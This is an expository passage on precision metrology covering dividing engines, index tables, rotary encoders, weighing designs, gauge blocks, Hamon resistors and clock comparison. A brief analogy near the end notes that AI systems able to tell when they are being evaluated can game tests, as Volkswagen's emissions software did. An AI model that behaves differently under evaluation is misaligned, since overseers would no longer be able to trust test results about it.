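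Other makers tried to get the divisions from a toothed wheel. Sharp's *Dividing engine* quotes the engineer John Smeaton's description of a machine built by the clockmaker Henry Hindley. It had a 13-inch wheel with 360 teeth, turned by a screw that pressed against the rim. Jesse Ramsden, an instrument maker in Piccadilly, built a much larger engine on this principle. The Commissioners of Longitude, the British body that rewarded improvements in navigation, paid him £615 for it. In return, he wrote *Description of an Engine for Dividing Mathematical Instruments* (1777), which explains how to build and use the engine. He also agreed to teach up to ten other makers and to divide brass sextants for six shillings each.

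Ramsden's engine had a bell-metal wheel 45 inches across with 2,160 teeth round its rim. One turn of the driving screw moved the wheel by one tooth, or 10 arcminutes. A small brass circle on the screw was divided into 60 parts, each worth 10 arcseconds, or about 28 micrometres at the rim. The operator fixed a sextant to the wheel, pressed a treadle to turn the screw by a set amount, and drew a line with a point that could move only towards or away from the centre. The frame that held the screw and the point also gripped the central spindle. Ramsden could therefore tolerate play in the socket under the wheel, and wrote that good fitting there was "by no means necessary".

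Ramsden still had to space 2,160 teeth evenly without a dividing engine. *Ramsden's Machine*, an encyclopaedia article of 1797, reprints his account of the method. He made two identical hardened screws and cut notches across the threads of one, so that it would cut like a saw when he pressed it against the rim. The rim had to be the right size to fit 2,160 threads. To find that size, he marked off 60 degrees on a separate piece of metal, which is easy because the straight line across 60 degrees equals the radius. He ran the cutter along its edge, counted the turns, and adjusted the wheel's radius in the proportion of 360 (a sixth of 2,160) to the number he counted.

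Next he divided a circle on the wheel by hand into five parts, divided each part into three, and halved the results four times, which gave 240 spaces of nine teeth each. Because he distrusted the divisions by five and three, he drew a second circle and divided it only by halving. The two sets of marks should have coincided every 135 teeth, at 16 places round the wheel. He compared them there against a fine silver wire, using a lens, and found no perceptible difference. This was a good check on the dividing, but he had drawn both circles from the same centre, so it would not have revealed an error in the centre itself.

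To cut the teeth, Ramsden lined up a mark with the wire, pressed the cutter against the rim and turned it nine times. He then released it and repeated the process at the next mark. If the rim had been too large by one whole tooth, a cutter run straight round would have finished 10 arcminutes out of place. Restarting at each of the 240 marks would have left only 1/240 of that error, or 2.5 arcseconds, in each group of nine teeth. After three rounds like this, he ran the cutter continuously for about 300 more. It touched several teeth at once and evened out the small steps between groups as it moved.

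The process could not guarantee the "perfect equality" of teeth that Ramsden claimed, because the cutter evened out each tooth only against its near neighbours. If the hand-made marks had drifted gradually ahead over a quarter of the wheel and fallen back over the next, the teeth touching the cutter would have been almost evenly spaced, and it would have removed little. Rowland later used an 11-inch nut to correct gradual errors like these in his screw. On Ramsden's wheel, their size depended mainly on the accuracy of the hand division, which is why his second circle mattered.

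The driving screw needed a thread about 1% coarser than that of the screw guiding its cutting tool, so Ramsden linked the two screws with gears of 198 and 200 teeth. According to Grace's Guide, few craftsmen had the skill, patience and materials to copy his engine, even with the full description. Using the engine took much less skill than building it, because the same wheel set the divisions on every sextant.

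### Tables that rest on every tooth

Ramsden's screw touched only a few teeth at a time, so an error in those teeth shifted the work out of position. A toothed index table engages all its teeth at once. It has two rings of teeth, one facing up from the base and one facing down from the rotating top. The operator lifts the top, turns it by a whole number of teeth and lowers it until the rings mesh all the way round.

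Each tooth is slightly out of place, and under load the metal gives a little at every contact. The top settles where the sideways forces balance. Let uᵢ be the error of tooth i on the upper ring, lᵢ the error of tooth i on the lower ring, and n the number of teeth. If the top has turned by s teeth and all the contacts are equally stiff, it settles at an angle that differs from the ideal by

φ(s) = (1/n) Σ (lᵢ₊ₛ − uᵢ).

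The sum includes every tooth on both rings whatever the value of s, so the result is always the average error of the lower ring minus the average error of the upper. This constant shift of the whole table does not change the angle between two settings, so an ideal table would divide the circle perfectly even with imperfect teeth.

Engineers call this elastic averaging. Real tables fall short of the ideal because some contacts are stiffer than others and some teeth may not touch. Suppose the tooth errors were independent, with a standard deviation of 4 arcseconds, and only a random half of the 1,440 tooth pairs carried the load. Each setting would then be off by about 0.15 arcseconds, far less than the error of a typical tooth.

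The Moore company's 1440 table, named for its number of teeth, moves in steps of 15 arcminutes. Two of them served as Italy's angle standard until about 2017, with an accuracy of 0.1 arcseconds, according to Pisani and Astrua (2017), in *The new INRIM rotating encoder angle comparator (REAC)*. Individual tables vary. The French laboratory LNE measured two Moore 1440s and found departures of up to 0.11 arcseconds in one and 0.41 in the other, according to Pirée (2013), in *Calibration of Index Tables*.

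Reeve (1975), in *The Calibration of Indexing Tables by Subdivision*, put the errors of a good index table at no more than about 0.25 arcseconds and its short-term repeatability at under 0.05 arcseconds. Because the settings are more repeatable than accurate, it is worth measuring the errors and correcting for them, as NBS did with its measuring machine.

### Two tables that calibrate each other

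Two angles on the same index table are hard to compare directly, so an engineer compares each with the angles of a second table. The engineer stacks the tables, puts a mirror on top and points an autocollimator at it. The engineer then turns the bottom table one way and the top table by the same nominal angle the other way, which should return the mirror to its starting direction. Any remaining rotation is the difference between the angles the two tables turned through.

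Suppose each table has three positions 120 degrees apart. The bottom table's angles have errors b₁, b₂ and b₃, and the top table's have errors t₁, t₂ and t₃. Each reading is a bottom error minus a top error. Comparing each bottom angle with each top angle gives nine readings, here in arcseconds.

| | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| b₂ | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
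| b₃ | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Column average | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

Each row contains a single b and all three t's. The t's sum to zero, so the row average is b. Likewise, each column average is −t. The bottom table's errors are therefore 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1, and the top table's are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2.

The engineer can also check these readings against one another, which was not possible with the four readings of the square block. The difference between the first two columns is t₂ − t₁, so it must be 0.4 in every row. If the engineer miscopies one reading, that row will disagree with the others. Averaging over n positions also reduces the noise. Estler finds that the uncertainty of each angle is slightly less than 1/√n times the uncertainty of one comparison.

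Fully comparing two 1440 tables at every tooth would take more than two million readings. Reeve instead divided each circle into twelve angles of 30 degrees, then one of these into six of 5 degrees, and one of those into five of 1 degree. Only the first stage has an exact total, 360 degrees. The 30-degree angle is measured, so its error spreads into the smaller angles, as it would with a step gauge. Reeve also calculated that, with twelve positions, comparing each angle with six on the other table instead of all twelve raises the standard deviation of the results by about 45 per cent.

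The method assumes that each table's errors stay the same during calibration and afterwards. Reeve reports that two NBS tables drifted slowly over several years, and that dismantling and cleaning a table usually changed its angles significantly. Dust in the teeth or different clamping could also change them.

Pirée reports that the Belgian laboratory SMD stacked its Moore tables and compared them in all 24 × 24 relative positions. Results for the same table differed by up to 0.5 arcseconds depending on whether it was on the top or the bottom. Further tests showed that a table's errors and stability both depended on the load it carried, so readings from one stack could agree perfectly and still apply only to a loaded table. SMD discovered the problem because it swapped the tables and also measured them with a pair of autocollimators. It used only the autocollimator results.

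### Several readings from one scale

Many modern instruments measure angles with a rotary encoder, a disc or drum with thousands of fine lines and a reading head that counts them as they pass. The lines are never perfectly spaced, and the disc is never perfectly centred on its axis. But if several heads read the same disc, each error passes every head in turn, so an engineer can find it without a second disc.

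Let E(θ) be the scale's error at angle θ, and space N heads equally round the disc. When the disc turns, every head registers the same true rotation plus the error of the lines beneath it. Subtracting the average of all the heads from the reading of one head removes the true rotation and leaves

D(θ) = E(θ) − (1/N)[E(θ) + E(θ + 360°/N) + … + E(θ + (N − 1)360°/N)].

As with a disc measured in N positions, the average in brackets keeps only the waves whose number of cycles per turn is a multiple of N. D is therefore the scale's error without those waves, which have the same value at every head. With five heads, for example, D leaves out the waves with 5, 10 and 15 cycles.

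The average of the heads is also a better reading of the angle than any single head's, because the only errors left in it are those that repeat a multiple of N times per turn. Pisani and Astrua's instrument at INRIM, Italy's national metrology institute, has an encoder that spins continuously between a fixed base and a movable table. Every line passes every head on each revolution, so averaging over a whole turn removes the spacing errors. But the table's axis was slightly off the encoder's, and with a single head on the table the readings varied by 18 arcseconds over a turn. Adding a second head on the opposite side reduced the error to within ±0.04 arcseconds. The remaining error rose and fell twice per turn, the lowest frequency that two opposite heads cannot cancel. Comparing the instrument with a Moore table in twelve relative positions revealed this error, so INRIM could correct for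 it.

*New Frontiers in Angle Metrology at the PTB* (Geckeler, Krause and colleagues, 2014) describes a more elaborate arrangement at Germany's national metrology institute. Its encoder has 131,072 lines and eight heads 45 degrees apart, which by themselves would miss waves with 8, 16 or 24 cycles. Eight more heads form pairs, each with half the separation of the one before, down to 2.81 degrees, or 1/128 of a turn. Only waves with a multiple of 128 cycles then remain hidden. The institute puts the standard uncertainty of the calibration at 0.001 arcseconds, about 5 nanometres at a distance of one metre. On average, its results differed from those of other methods and outside laboratories by less than that.

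The heads can calibrate the encoder in place, without the stacking that caused trouble for index tables. They cannot correct errors in how the electronics divide the space between two lines, which this instrument splits into thousands of parts. Geckeler and colleagues measured those errors by comparing the encoder with an autocollimator in three relative positions, and found that they were about 0.001 arcseconds.

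### How closely laboratories agree

Uncertainties are larger when laboratories measure an object they can send to one another. *Calibration of Angle Standards* (Astrua, Pisani and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which 22 institutes measured steel or glass polygons with twelve mirrored sides between 2021 and 2023. The institutes worked in two groups, each with its own polygon. The table gives four results from the first group.

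| Laboratory | Main instrument | Standard uncertainty (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| VTT MIKES, Finland | rotary table with encoder | 0.023 |
| LNE, France | rotary table with two encoders | 0.025 |
| CMI, Czech Republic | self-calibrating rotary table | 0.026 to 0.038 |
| NPL, United Kingdom | Moore 1440 index table | 0.043 |

These four laboratories agreed to within 0.06 arcseconds on all twelve angles, although only one used meshing teeth. INRIM, which ran the comparison, differed from VTT MIKES by up to 0.10 arcseconds. Some of the difficulty comes from the polygon. Geckeler and colleagues note that its faces are not perfectly flat, which affects the autocollimator's readings.

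The published figures also show that closure can catch some errors and miss others. One laboratory's twelve errors add up to 5.34 arcseconds instead of zero. Its second value is +2.84, while the nine other laboratories in its group have values between −1.97 and −3.34, so someone probably dropped a minus sign. Restoring it brings the total to −0.34. In the other group, one laboratory's errors add up to exactly zero, yet it gives −0.16 for an angle that the four laboratories in the table put between 0.32 and 0.36. This value is off by about half an arcsecond, five times its stated uncertainty, but errors elsewhere round the polygon cancel it in the total.

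## Comparing near-equals: weights, gauge blocks, resistors and clocks

Many instruments need only a rough scale if they measure small differences between nearly equal things, as the autocollimators did when comparing the corners of a square block. If a balance shows a difference of 5 mg between two kilogram weights and its scale is wrong by 1 per cent, the comparison is off by 0.05 mg, or one part in 20 million. But the engineer still needs a standard of known size that is nearly equal to the object under test, and if none exists, has to build one from other pieces.

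### Weighing with unequal arms

A traditional balance is a beam that pivots near its middle, with a pan at each end. If the left arm is longer by one part in 100,000, a kilogram in the left pan balances a weight in the right pan that is 10 mg heavier.

The eighteenth-century French physicist Jean-Charles de Borda suggested a way round this, now called substitution weighing. The operator puts the standard in one pan and balances it with any counterweight, then replaces the standard with the unknown weight. Both press on the same arm, so its length affects them equally, and any change in the beam's position comes from the difference in their weights. The operator doesn't need to know the counterweight's mass, as long as it stays the same.

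The other method, usually credited to Carl Friedrich Gauss, exchanges the pans. Let l and r be the lengths of the left and right arms. An unknown mass X in the left pan balances known weights W₁ in the right, and after the exchange it balances W₂ in the left:

Xl = W₁r, Xr = W₂l.

Multiplying the two equations cancels both arm lengths and gives X = √(W₁W₂), which for nearly equal weights is practically the average. If W₁ is 1000.012 g and W₂ is 999.992 g, then X is 1000.002 g. Half the difference between W₁ and W₂, 10 mg, is the error from the unequal arms. A bricklayer makes the same calculation after turning a level end for end.

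A balance can also drift while the operator works. In NIST's *Weighing by Double Substitution Using an Equal-Arm Balance*, the operator weighs the standard and the unknown twice each, in the order standard, unknown, unknown, standard. If the reading rises by d from each weighing to the next, the drift adds 0 and 3d to the readings for the standard, and d and 2d to those for the unknown. Both averages rise by 1.5d, so a steady drift cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

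The operator still has to convert the beam's movement into milligrams. The formula in *TB 9-6670-254-50*, a US Army calibration bulletin, does this with a small extra weight of known mass. The shift this weight causes gives the value of one scale division.

These methods remove the errors of the balance, but air causes an error that depends on the weights. Air pushes each weight up in proportion to its volume. A steel kilogram takes up about 79 cubic centimetres more than a platinum-iridium one, so it seems about 94 mg lighter. Exchanging the pans does not reveal this error, so the operator has to calculate it from the volumes and the density of the air.

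### Dividing a kilogram

A laboratory's most accurate mass standard may be a single platinum-iridium kilogram. SWI's *Weighing Schemes* (2005) points out that the laboratory cannot find the mass of a 200 g weight by comparing it directly with that kilogram. Instead, it compares groups of weights that should have equal totals. A common set contains weights of 500, 200, 200 and 100 g, which together make a kilogram. One of the 200 g weights has a dot to distinguish it from the other.

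The comparisons also need a second 100 g, which can be made up of smaller weights (50, 20, 20 and 10 g). Suppose the laboratory corrects for the known error of its kilogram and then makes six weighings.

| One pan | Other pan | First pan heavier by (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 + 200 + 200• + 100 | kilogram | 0.40 |
| 500 | 200 + 200• + 100 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 200• | −0.15 |
| 200 | 100 + small group | −0.30 |
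| 200• | 100 + small group | −0.15 |
| 100 | small group | 0.10 |

Adding the first two results gives twice the error of the 500 g weight, which is therefore 0.30 mg too heavy. The next three weights must then be 0.10 mg too heavy in total. The other comparisons show that the 200 g weight is 0.10 mg too light, its dotted partner is 0.05 mg too heavy and the 100 g weight is 0.15 mg too heavy. The small group is 0.05 mg too heavy, and now that the laboratory knows its total, it can repeat the process with the 50, 20, 20 and 10 g weights.

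There are six results for five unknowns, which leaves one check, that the third result must equal the fourth minus the fifth. If the fifth had come out as −0.12 mg instead of −0.15 mg, the three would disagree by 0.03 mg, and a least-squares calculation would adjust each of them by 0.01 mg. The check doesn't involve the first weighing, so a mistake there would pass unnoticed. To check it, the laboratory could weigh the kilogram again with the small group in place of the 100 g weight.

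*Designs for the Calibration of Standards of Mass* (Cameron, Croarkin and Raybold, 1977) sets out weighing designs for NBS. The choice of design affects how errors spread. Lee and Choi looked for designs that split the weighings between two balances in *Calibration Designs of Mass Standards for 2 Comparators in a Decade Series* (2000). Earlier researchers had found that splitting the weighings could make the errors in the calculated masses correlated, even when the same design gave independent errors on one balance.

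Two kinds of error remain. If each weighing has a random error of 0.01 mg, the six results above give the 500 g weight to about 0.007 mg and the 100 g weight to about 0.005 mg. Relative to its mass, the smaller weight's uncertainty is more than three times as large. An unknown error in the kilogram also passes down the set. If the kilogram is 0.1 mg heavier than its certificate states, the 500 g weight is 0.05 mg heavier than calculated and the 100 g weight is 0.01 mg heavier, but all six weighings still agree with one another.

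### Gauge blocks that change places

A gauge block is a small piece of hard steel with two flat, parallel faces a specified distance apart. *The Gage Block Handbook* (Doiron and Beers, 1995) traces the idea to C. E. Johansson, a Swedish machinist, in 1896. Johansson realised that blocks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 mm could be combined to give every whole number of millimetres from 1 to 15. Machinists join the blocks by wringing, which means sliding two clean blocks together with a trace of grease so that they stick. The film between them is only about 25 nanometres thick.

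During the First World War, American factories could no longer get enough Swedish gauge blocks. According to *War Work of the Bureau of Standards* (1921), an inventor brought NBS a new method of making them in 1917, and the War Department paid to develop it. The inventor was William Hoke of St Louis. Doiron's *Methods for Standardizing and Testing Precision Gage Blocks* reports that NBS made 50 sets of 81 blocks each, in sizes from 0.05 to 4 inches.

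Hoke explained his process in *Method of and machine for making gauges and other articles* (1924), a patent filed in 1919. The maker puts a group of slightly oversized blocks between two flat plates coated with fine abrasive. The upper plate rests on the blocks and can tilt. It first touches only the longest blocks and wears them down until it touches every block.

At this stage the blocks all fit between the plates, but they may still differ in length because the upper plate may be sloping. If four blocks in a row exceed a common length by 6, 4, 2 and 0 micrometres, the plate can still touch all four by tilting. Reversing the whole row would only tilt the plate the other way.

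The maker therefore mixes long and short blocks. If the order becomes 2, 6, 0, 4, the plate rests on the blocks marked 6 and 4. If these two blocks wear equally, as in the ideal case, each loses 5 micrometres before the plate reaches the other two. The row then measures 2, 1, 0 and −1, so the range has fallen from 6 to 3 micrometres. Rearranging and lapping the row again in the same way halves the range again, and ten rounds would reduce it about a thousandfold. Hoke's machine moved two groups of blocks in opposite directions to share the load evenly. Hoke also rotated individual blocks by half a turn, which would expose a block that was longer on one side than the other.

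The plates do not have to be perfect, but the pieces have to be moved over them in a way that suits their flaws. In an earlier patent of the same title (1924), filed in 1918, Hoke considered four pieces of metal, three of which hold the plates apart while the fourth is lapped. If the pieces take turns being the fourth and one plate has a raised spot, the piece being lapped always comes out thinner than the others, so the sizes never become equal. Hoke instead kept the same three pieces as supports and passed all the others over the same parts of the plates. Those other pieces then match one another, even if the plates are uneven and the supports differ in size.

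Moving the blocks could not remove a fault that all of them shared. Doiron writes that almost any error in the process tended to leave the faces slightly domed. The solution was a hole through the centre of each block, where the dome would have been highest. Square blocks with a central hole are still called Hoke blocks.

### Fixing the common size

Lapping made the blocks equal but did not make them the right length, just as Rowland's grinding evened out a screw without correcting its average pitch. Hoke therefore kept lapping the matched blocks until they measured the intended size. In his earlier patent, he suggested stacking several blocks and comparing the stack with a known standard. If ten equal blocks are each 0.1 micrometres too long, the stack is 1 micrometre too long, ignoring the films between the blocks, so the error is easier to see.

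NBS needed a better standard for this because the contact instruments then in use could be wrong by 0.5 micrometres, as much as the whole error that a workshop could accept in a block. Peters and Boyd began measuring blocks with light in December 1917, as they describe in *Interference Methods for Standardizing and Testing Precision Gage Blocks* (1922). They placed a block between two glass plates and used the interference rings to find its length in wavelengths of light from neon and helium. Scientists had already compared these wavelengths with the metre to about one part in four million. Several measurements on the same day agreed to 0.025 micrometres, and checks between sets showed no error larger than 0.07 micrometres. The measured blocks then served as standards for testing others.

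To test a block, Peters and Boyd set it beside a standard of the same nominal length on a flat base and laid a sloping glass plate across both. Each block showed its own row of fringes. A shift of one fringe between the rows meant that the blocks differed in length by about 0.3 micrometres, and the observer could judge one or two tenths of a fringe. Two workers tested about 30,000 blocks in a year this way. Doiron explains in *Gauge Blocks* that such comparisons long required a standard of nearly the same length because the most precise instruments had very short ranges. Newer sensors have longer ranges, so the lengths no longer need to be so close.

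One long block could calibrate several shorter ones. Let G be the known length of a 6-inch block and A, B and C the lengths of three blocks of about 3 inches. Comparing pairs of the short blocks with the long one gives small differences a, b and c:

A + B = G + a, B + C = G + b, C + A = G + c.

These equations have the same form as those for the centres of three surface plates, and solving them gives the length of each short block. A film between two blocks makes a stack slightly longer, so the accepted definition of a block's length includes one film.

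Comparing blocks of the same steel at the same temperature also removes most of the effect of thermal expansion. But Peters and Boyd found that the steels in use expanded at different rates. For two 1-inch blocks with the highest and lowest rates, the difference in expansion would be about 0.05 micrometres per degree.

The blocks also changed with age. One 1-inch block grew by 1.2 micrometres in about a year, and a 3-inch block shrank by 3.8 micrometres in fifteen months. If every block in a set shrank in the same proportion, comparing them with one another would not reveal the change, but measuring one against the wavelength of light would.

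### Ten resistors and a ratio of a hundred

Electrical laboratories compare resistors most accurately when their values are nearly equal. To calibrate a 10,000-ohm resistor from a 100-ohm standard, they need a device that can closely match first one and then the other. B. V. Hamon described such a device in 1954. It contains ten nearly equal resistors, which the operator can connect in series, so that the same current passes through all of them, or in parallel, so that the current divides among them.

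Ten resistors of 1,000 ohms give 10,000 ohms in series and 100 ohms in parallel. The operator first compares them in parallel with a 100-ohm standard, then reconnects them in series and compares them with an unknown resistor of about 10,000 ohms. Both comparisons are between near-equals, and the factor of 100 between the standard and the unknown comes from the number of resistors.

Real resistors differ slightly. Let R be the average resistance and let resistor i have the value R(1 + eᵢ), so that the relative errors eᵢ add up to zero. The series resistance is exactly

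S = 10R.

For the parallel resistance P, the reciprocals add:

1/P = (1/R) Σ 1/(1 + eᵢ) ≈ (1/R) Σ (1 − eᵢ + eᵢ²).

The errors in the middle term cancel because their sum is zero. If v is the average of eᵢ², which is the variance of the relative errors, then 1/P is (10/R)(1 + v) and

S/P ≈ 100(1 + v).

Errors of one part in 10,000 therefore change the ratio by about one part in 100 million. The effect is easier to check with larger errors. Resistors of 99 and 101 ohms make 200 ohms in series and 49.995 ohms in parallel, a ratio of 4.0004 instead of 4. Each resistor differs from their average by 1 per cent, but the ratio is wrong by only 0.01 per cent.

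Not every connection has this advantage. Nine of the resistors, joined in three rows of three, have about a tenth of the resistance of all ten in series. But the error in this ratio is a tenth of the difference between the remaining resistor and the average of the nine. A difference of one part in 10,000 makes the ratio wrong by one part in 100,000, so the operator must measure the remaining resistor separately.

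The calculation also assumes that the ten resistors keep their values when the operator reconnects them. At the same total voltage, each receives a hundred times as much power in parallel as in series. If the heat raises all ten resistances by one part in a million, the ratio changes by one part in a million, however well they match. Contacts cause a similar problem. If they added 0.1 milliohm in series with each 10-ohm resistor only in the parallel connection, the ratio would shift by one part in 100,000. Gorini (1972), in *Errors in the Parallel Connection of a 100 : 1 Series-Parallel Buildup*, needed 15 formulas to cover such errors.

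These effects help explain why practical figures differ so much. The supplier Triplepoint describes a Hamon standard with a calculated ratio accuracy better than one part in 100 million and wire chosen so that its resistors respond alike to temperature and power. In *Influence of switch resistance in Hamon Dividers*, a discussion on an electronics forum, an engineer puts the error of a commercial device below one part in a million, with resistors accurate to 20 parts in a million. Squaring the resistors' error would give only 0.4 parts in a billion, so resistor mismatch alone does not limit the device's accuracy.

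Engineers can also use resistors to check the resistance bridge, the instrument that compares them. *A simple resistance network for calibrating resistance bridges* describes four resistors that an operator can connect in 35 ways. The rules for series and parallel connections relate all 35 values to the original four, so the operator can check the bridge's readings against one another. The network can calibrate a bridge to about one part in 100 million.

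### Three clocks without a better clock

A laboratory with the steadiest clocks available has no better clock to compare them with, so it can only record how each pair drifts apart. Engineers often summarise a clock's unsteadiness by its Allan variance. They average its rate over successive intervals, such as days, find the change from each interval to the next, and take half the average of the squared changes. A clock that always runs fast by the same amount has an Allan variance of zero, so the figure measures repeatability and not accuracy.

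In 1974, Gray and Allan introduced a way to separate the variances of three clocks, known as the three-cornered hat. If the clocks vary independently, the variance of the difference between two clocks is the sum of their separate variances. Writing A, B and C for the variances of the clocks, suppose the comparisons give

A + B = 5, C + A = 10, B + C = 13.

Each clock's variance is half the result of adding the variances of the two pairs that include it and subtracting the variance of the third pair. A's variance is therefore (5 + 10 − 13)/2 = 1, and the same calculation gives 4 for B and 9 for C.

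The method works best when the clocks are about equally steady. Suppose clock A has a variance of 1, and B and C each have a variance of 100. The pair variances for AB, AC and BC should then be 101, 101 and 200. If a 2 per cent error raises the BC figure to 204, the calculated variance for A is (101 + 101 − 204)/2 = −1, which is impossible because a variance is an average of squares.

Clocks in the same room may also share disturbances. A contributor to *3-Cornered Hat fails with negative variances*, a thread on a precise-timing mailing list, noticed that temperature changes caused correlated errors in neighbouring oscillators. Suppose a common disturbance with a variance of 16 affects all three clocks equally, so that their true variances are 17, 20 and 25. The disturbance cancels in every difference between clocks, so the method still gives 1, 4 and 9. It underestimates all three variances,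 and the first clock's true variance is 17 times its estimate. Collecting more readings would make the estimates more precise but would not remove this error.

If the clocks share disturbances unequally, the estimates can go wrong in either direction. Let c_AB be the covariance of clocks A and B, a measure of how far they vary together, and define c_CA and c_BC similarly. The variance of the difference between A and B is now A + B − 2c_AB, and the estimate for clock A becomes

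A − c_AB − c_CA + c_BC.

If the true variances are 1, 4 and 9, and only A and B vary together, with a covariance of 1.5, the estimates are −0.5, 2.5 and 10.5. The engineer can at least tell from the negative variance that something is wrong, whereas the common disturbance produced no such sign.

Camp (2010), in *Frequency Stability of An Individual Oscillator*, advises engineers who get one negative variance to use the two positive results and drop the third. That may be reasonable if the negative value is a chance error from a very steady clock, but in the example above the correlation has also distorted the positive results. *Estimating the stability of N clocks with correlations* (2000) instead allows for correlations and applies its method to atomic clocks at the US Naval Observatory. *Characterization of frequency standard instability by estimation of their covariance matrix* attributes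 the correlations seen in real clocks mainly to environmental conditions.

Such methods cannot recover the correlations from the comparisons alone. N clocks form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, each with a measured variance and an unknown covariance. The clocks' N individual variances are also unknown, so there are N more unknowns than measurements. The engineer must also assume something, for example that the correlations are as small as the data allow.

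Suppose the laboratory adds a fourth clock, D, in another building, where the disturbance doesn't reach it. D's true variance is 4. The differences between D and the first three clocks include the disturbance. When the engineer applies the three-cornered hat to A, B and D, clock A still gets a variance of 1, but D gets 20, because the method assigns the other clocks' shared disturbance to D.

Adding a fifth clock, E, identical to D and independent of all the others, exposes the inconsistency. Comparing A, B and C gives clock A a variance of 1, while comparing A, D and E gives it a variance of 17. Yet the comparisons would be exactly the same if A, B and C were independent and D and E shared the disturbance instead. To find out which group shares it, the laboratory could change the temperature in one room and see whether the clocks there speed up or slow down relative to the others.

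## What lets less accurate tools certify more accurate ones

Whitworth's plates, Rowland's screw and Ramsden's wheel all became more accurate than the tools that made them. But comparing three clocks in one room can give variance estimates that are all far too low, with no sign of error. Seven features separate procedures that work from those that fail. Five determine whether a set of comparisons can prove anything, one limits how accurate the result can be, and one matters only when the engineer goes on to correct the object.

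### What the comparisons need

A comparison shows only how two objects relate to each other, so it can test only properties that depend on that relation. It can test flatness because plates that fit one another in enough positions must be flat. It cannot test whether a screw has the intended pitch. Rowland's nut ran smoothly once the threads were evenly spaced, whether or not the pitch was right. Similarly, Hoke's lapping made gauge blocks equal without making them the right length.

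The instrument must show small differences well, but it can measure whole sizes badly. Hale explains this using dynamic range, which is an instrument's range divided by its resolution. Measuring a metre bar directly to 0.1 micrometres takes a dynamic range of ten million, while comparing two bars that differ by no more than 10 micrometres, to the same resolution, takes only a hundred. Maudslay and Barton judged their two screws by eye, so they missed the errors that Troughton's microscopes exposed. Averaging can sometimes make up for a coarse instrument, but it can't reveal small gaps if a film of colour hides them all.

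There must also be enough different arrangements to separate the errors. Let e be the list of unknown errors, m the list of readings, and C a table of numbers recording how each arrangement combines the errors, so that

m = Ce.

If C is the matrix that converts errors into readings, the procedure cannot detect any pattern of errors h for which Ch = 0, because adding h to the true errors changes none of the readings. For three plates compared in pairs, the only such pattern has every centre height equal to zero. A ring of four plates, each compared with its two neighbours, also allows centre heights of 6, −6, 6, −6, so it can miss errors that three plates would reveal, even though it uses more comparisons.

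The equations combine readings from different moments, so the errors must not change between readings. In the usual reversal test of a square on a machine tool, the machine travels along one stretch of its horizontal axis before the operator turns the square and another stretch afterwards. If the axis is slightly bowed, the two stretches slope differently, and the difference causes an error in the calculated angle. Hale proposes a test with four positions that measures the bow as well. For work on spindles, Hale suggests a mount with three V-shaped grooves, which seats the object in the same place each time. A steady change does less harm than an irregular one, because an operator can choose an order of weighings that cancels it. Clock errors change constantly, and the three-cornered hat relies on the weaker condition that the amount of variation stays the same.

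Comparisons may not reveal an error that affects them all equally. Sag left a hidden dome in all three surface plates, but a constant error in the autocollimators did not affect the results for the square block. The block calculation treated the fixed angle between the two autocollimators as an extra unknown, which absorbed the constant error. The known total of 360 degrees, an example of what Estler calls "auxiliary information", supplied the extra equation needed to solve for that unknown. The plate comparisons had no extra unknown for the sag and no extra equation to solve for it.

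Finally, the object must not change its behaviour in response to the test. Engineers rarely state this condition, because a plate does not become flatter when someone checks it. But some of their objects do respond physically to testing. The Belgian laboratory's index tables changed under load, and current heats a Hamon resistor. Engineers can detect such changes by testing under different conditions, as the laboratory did when it swapped its tables.

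Errors are harder to catch when the thing being tested responds to the test itself. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the standard driving pattern of an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. Repeating the official test more carefully would have given the same wrong answer, but measurements on the open road showed the higher emissions. AI systems that can tell when someone is evaluating them pose the same problem.

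### Why flatness needs no standard and the metre does

Engineers can produce flatness, squareness and equal division without a standard because they can rearrange the work and compare it with itself, which exposes any error. If three plates fit each other in every pairing, or a carpenter's square gives the same line after it is flipped over, the error must equal its own negative, so it must be zero. On a circle, engineers can move each space into its neighbour's place. If the reading never changes, the spaces are equal, and their size is known because they add up to a full turn.

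Hale calls symmetry "the key ingredient" in reversal. The axis about which the machinist turns the object acts as a perfect reference, so they don't need a true plane or a true right angle to copy.

A length error does not reverse, so a bar that is 10 micrometres too long is still 10 micrometres too long after the machinist turns it end for end. Suppose every object in a workshop, including the rulers and gauges, were 1 per cent larger. The plates would still fit, the corners of a square block would still total 360 degrees, and each bar would still match its gauge. No comparison of lengths inside the workshop could show that its metre was wrong. Likewise, if every weight in a laboratory were 1 per cent heavier, they would all still balance. Comparisons can establish ratios, such as Hamon's factor of a hundred or the division of a kilogram, but the size of the standard at the top of the series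 has to come from elsewhere.

People settle that size by agreement, and they need something reproducible to agree on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, a metal bar served as the standard metre until 1960. Since 2019, the kilogram has been defined by fixing the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m² s⁻¹. A laboratory no longer needs a particular piece of metal, but it needs equipment and a good deal of physical theory to link a weight to the constant. The standard still has to come from something other than comparing weights with one another.

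### When repeated correction stops helping

Measuring an error is one task and removing it is another. Let e be the size of the error before a round of correction, k the fraction of it that remains afterwards, and b the new error that the round adds. Then

e(next) = k·e + b.

The error stops changing when e = k·e + b, so for k below 1 it settles at b/(1 − k). With k = 0.5 and b = 1, it settles at 2. If k is 1 or more and each round adds some error, the error grows without limit. The table shows an error that starts at 10, with b = 1.

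| Round | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | 16.6 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 14 | 19.3 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 15 | 22.2 |

Copying one screw from another on a lathe has k = 1. Holtzapffel's rotation of three plates, with each correction split 60:40, has k = 0.2. Hoke's rearranged blocks have k = 0.5 in the ideal case. But if each round of lapping added 0.05 micrometres to the range of their lengths, that range would settle near 0.1 micrometres, and further rounds would not reduce it.

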